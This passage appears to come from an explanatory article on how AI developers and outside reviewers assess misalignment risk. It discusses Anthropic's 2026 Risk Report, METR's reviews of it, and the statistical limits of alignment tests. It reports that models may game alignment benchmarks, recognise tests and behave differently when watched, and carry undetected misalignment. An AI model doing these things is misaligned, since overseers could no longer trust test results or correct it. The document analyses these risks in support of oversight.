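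Shelving a model keeps its faults away from users but doesn't remove their cause. OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer, but if developers adjust training until the next model passes an alignment test, the test gradually becomes another training target. Suppose a flawed model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tries ten flawed versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Training directly on similar test cases could raise it much further. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

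Outside reviewers can ask such questions if the company lets them see enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. As part of this argument, the company considers it only "somewhat unlikely" that its training processes produced pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about. It adds evidence from earlier models, deliberately bad training processes and its alignment tests, and concludes that severe misalignment of this kind is "very unlikely".

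The extra evidence helps less if the different parts could all be wrong for the same reason. If four independent checks each miss a real problem half the time, all four will miss it about 6% of the time. If they all depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as elsewhere, that figure could be close to 50%. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

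Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, much of what kept people safe from these models will weaken as models improve.

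The review was itself a limited form of oversight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Examples that were in the internal version but not the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

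METR had much more access for a second review, which dealt with the risks of AI systems automating AI research. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different questions, so comparing them doesn't show what the extra access achieved. In both cases METR could advise and object, but Anthropic decided whether to change the training or hold back a model.
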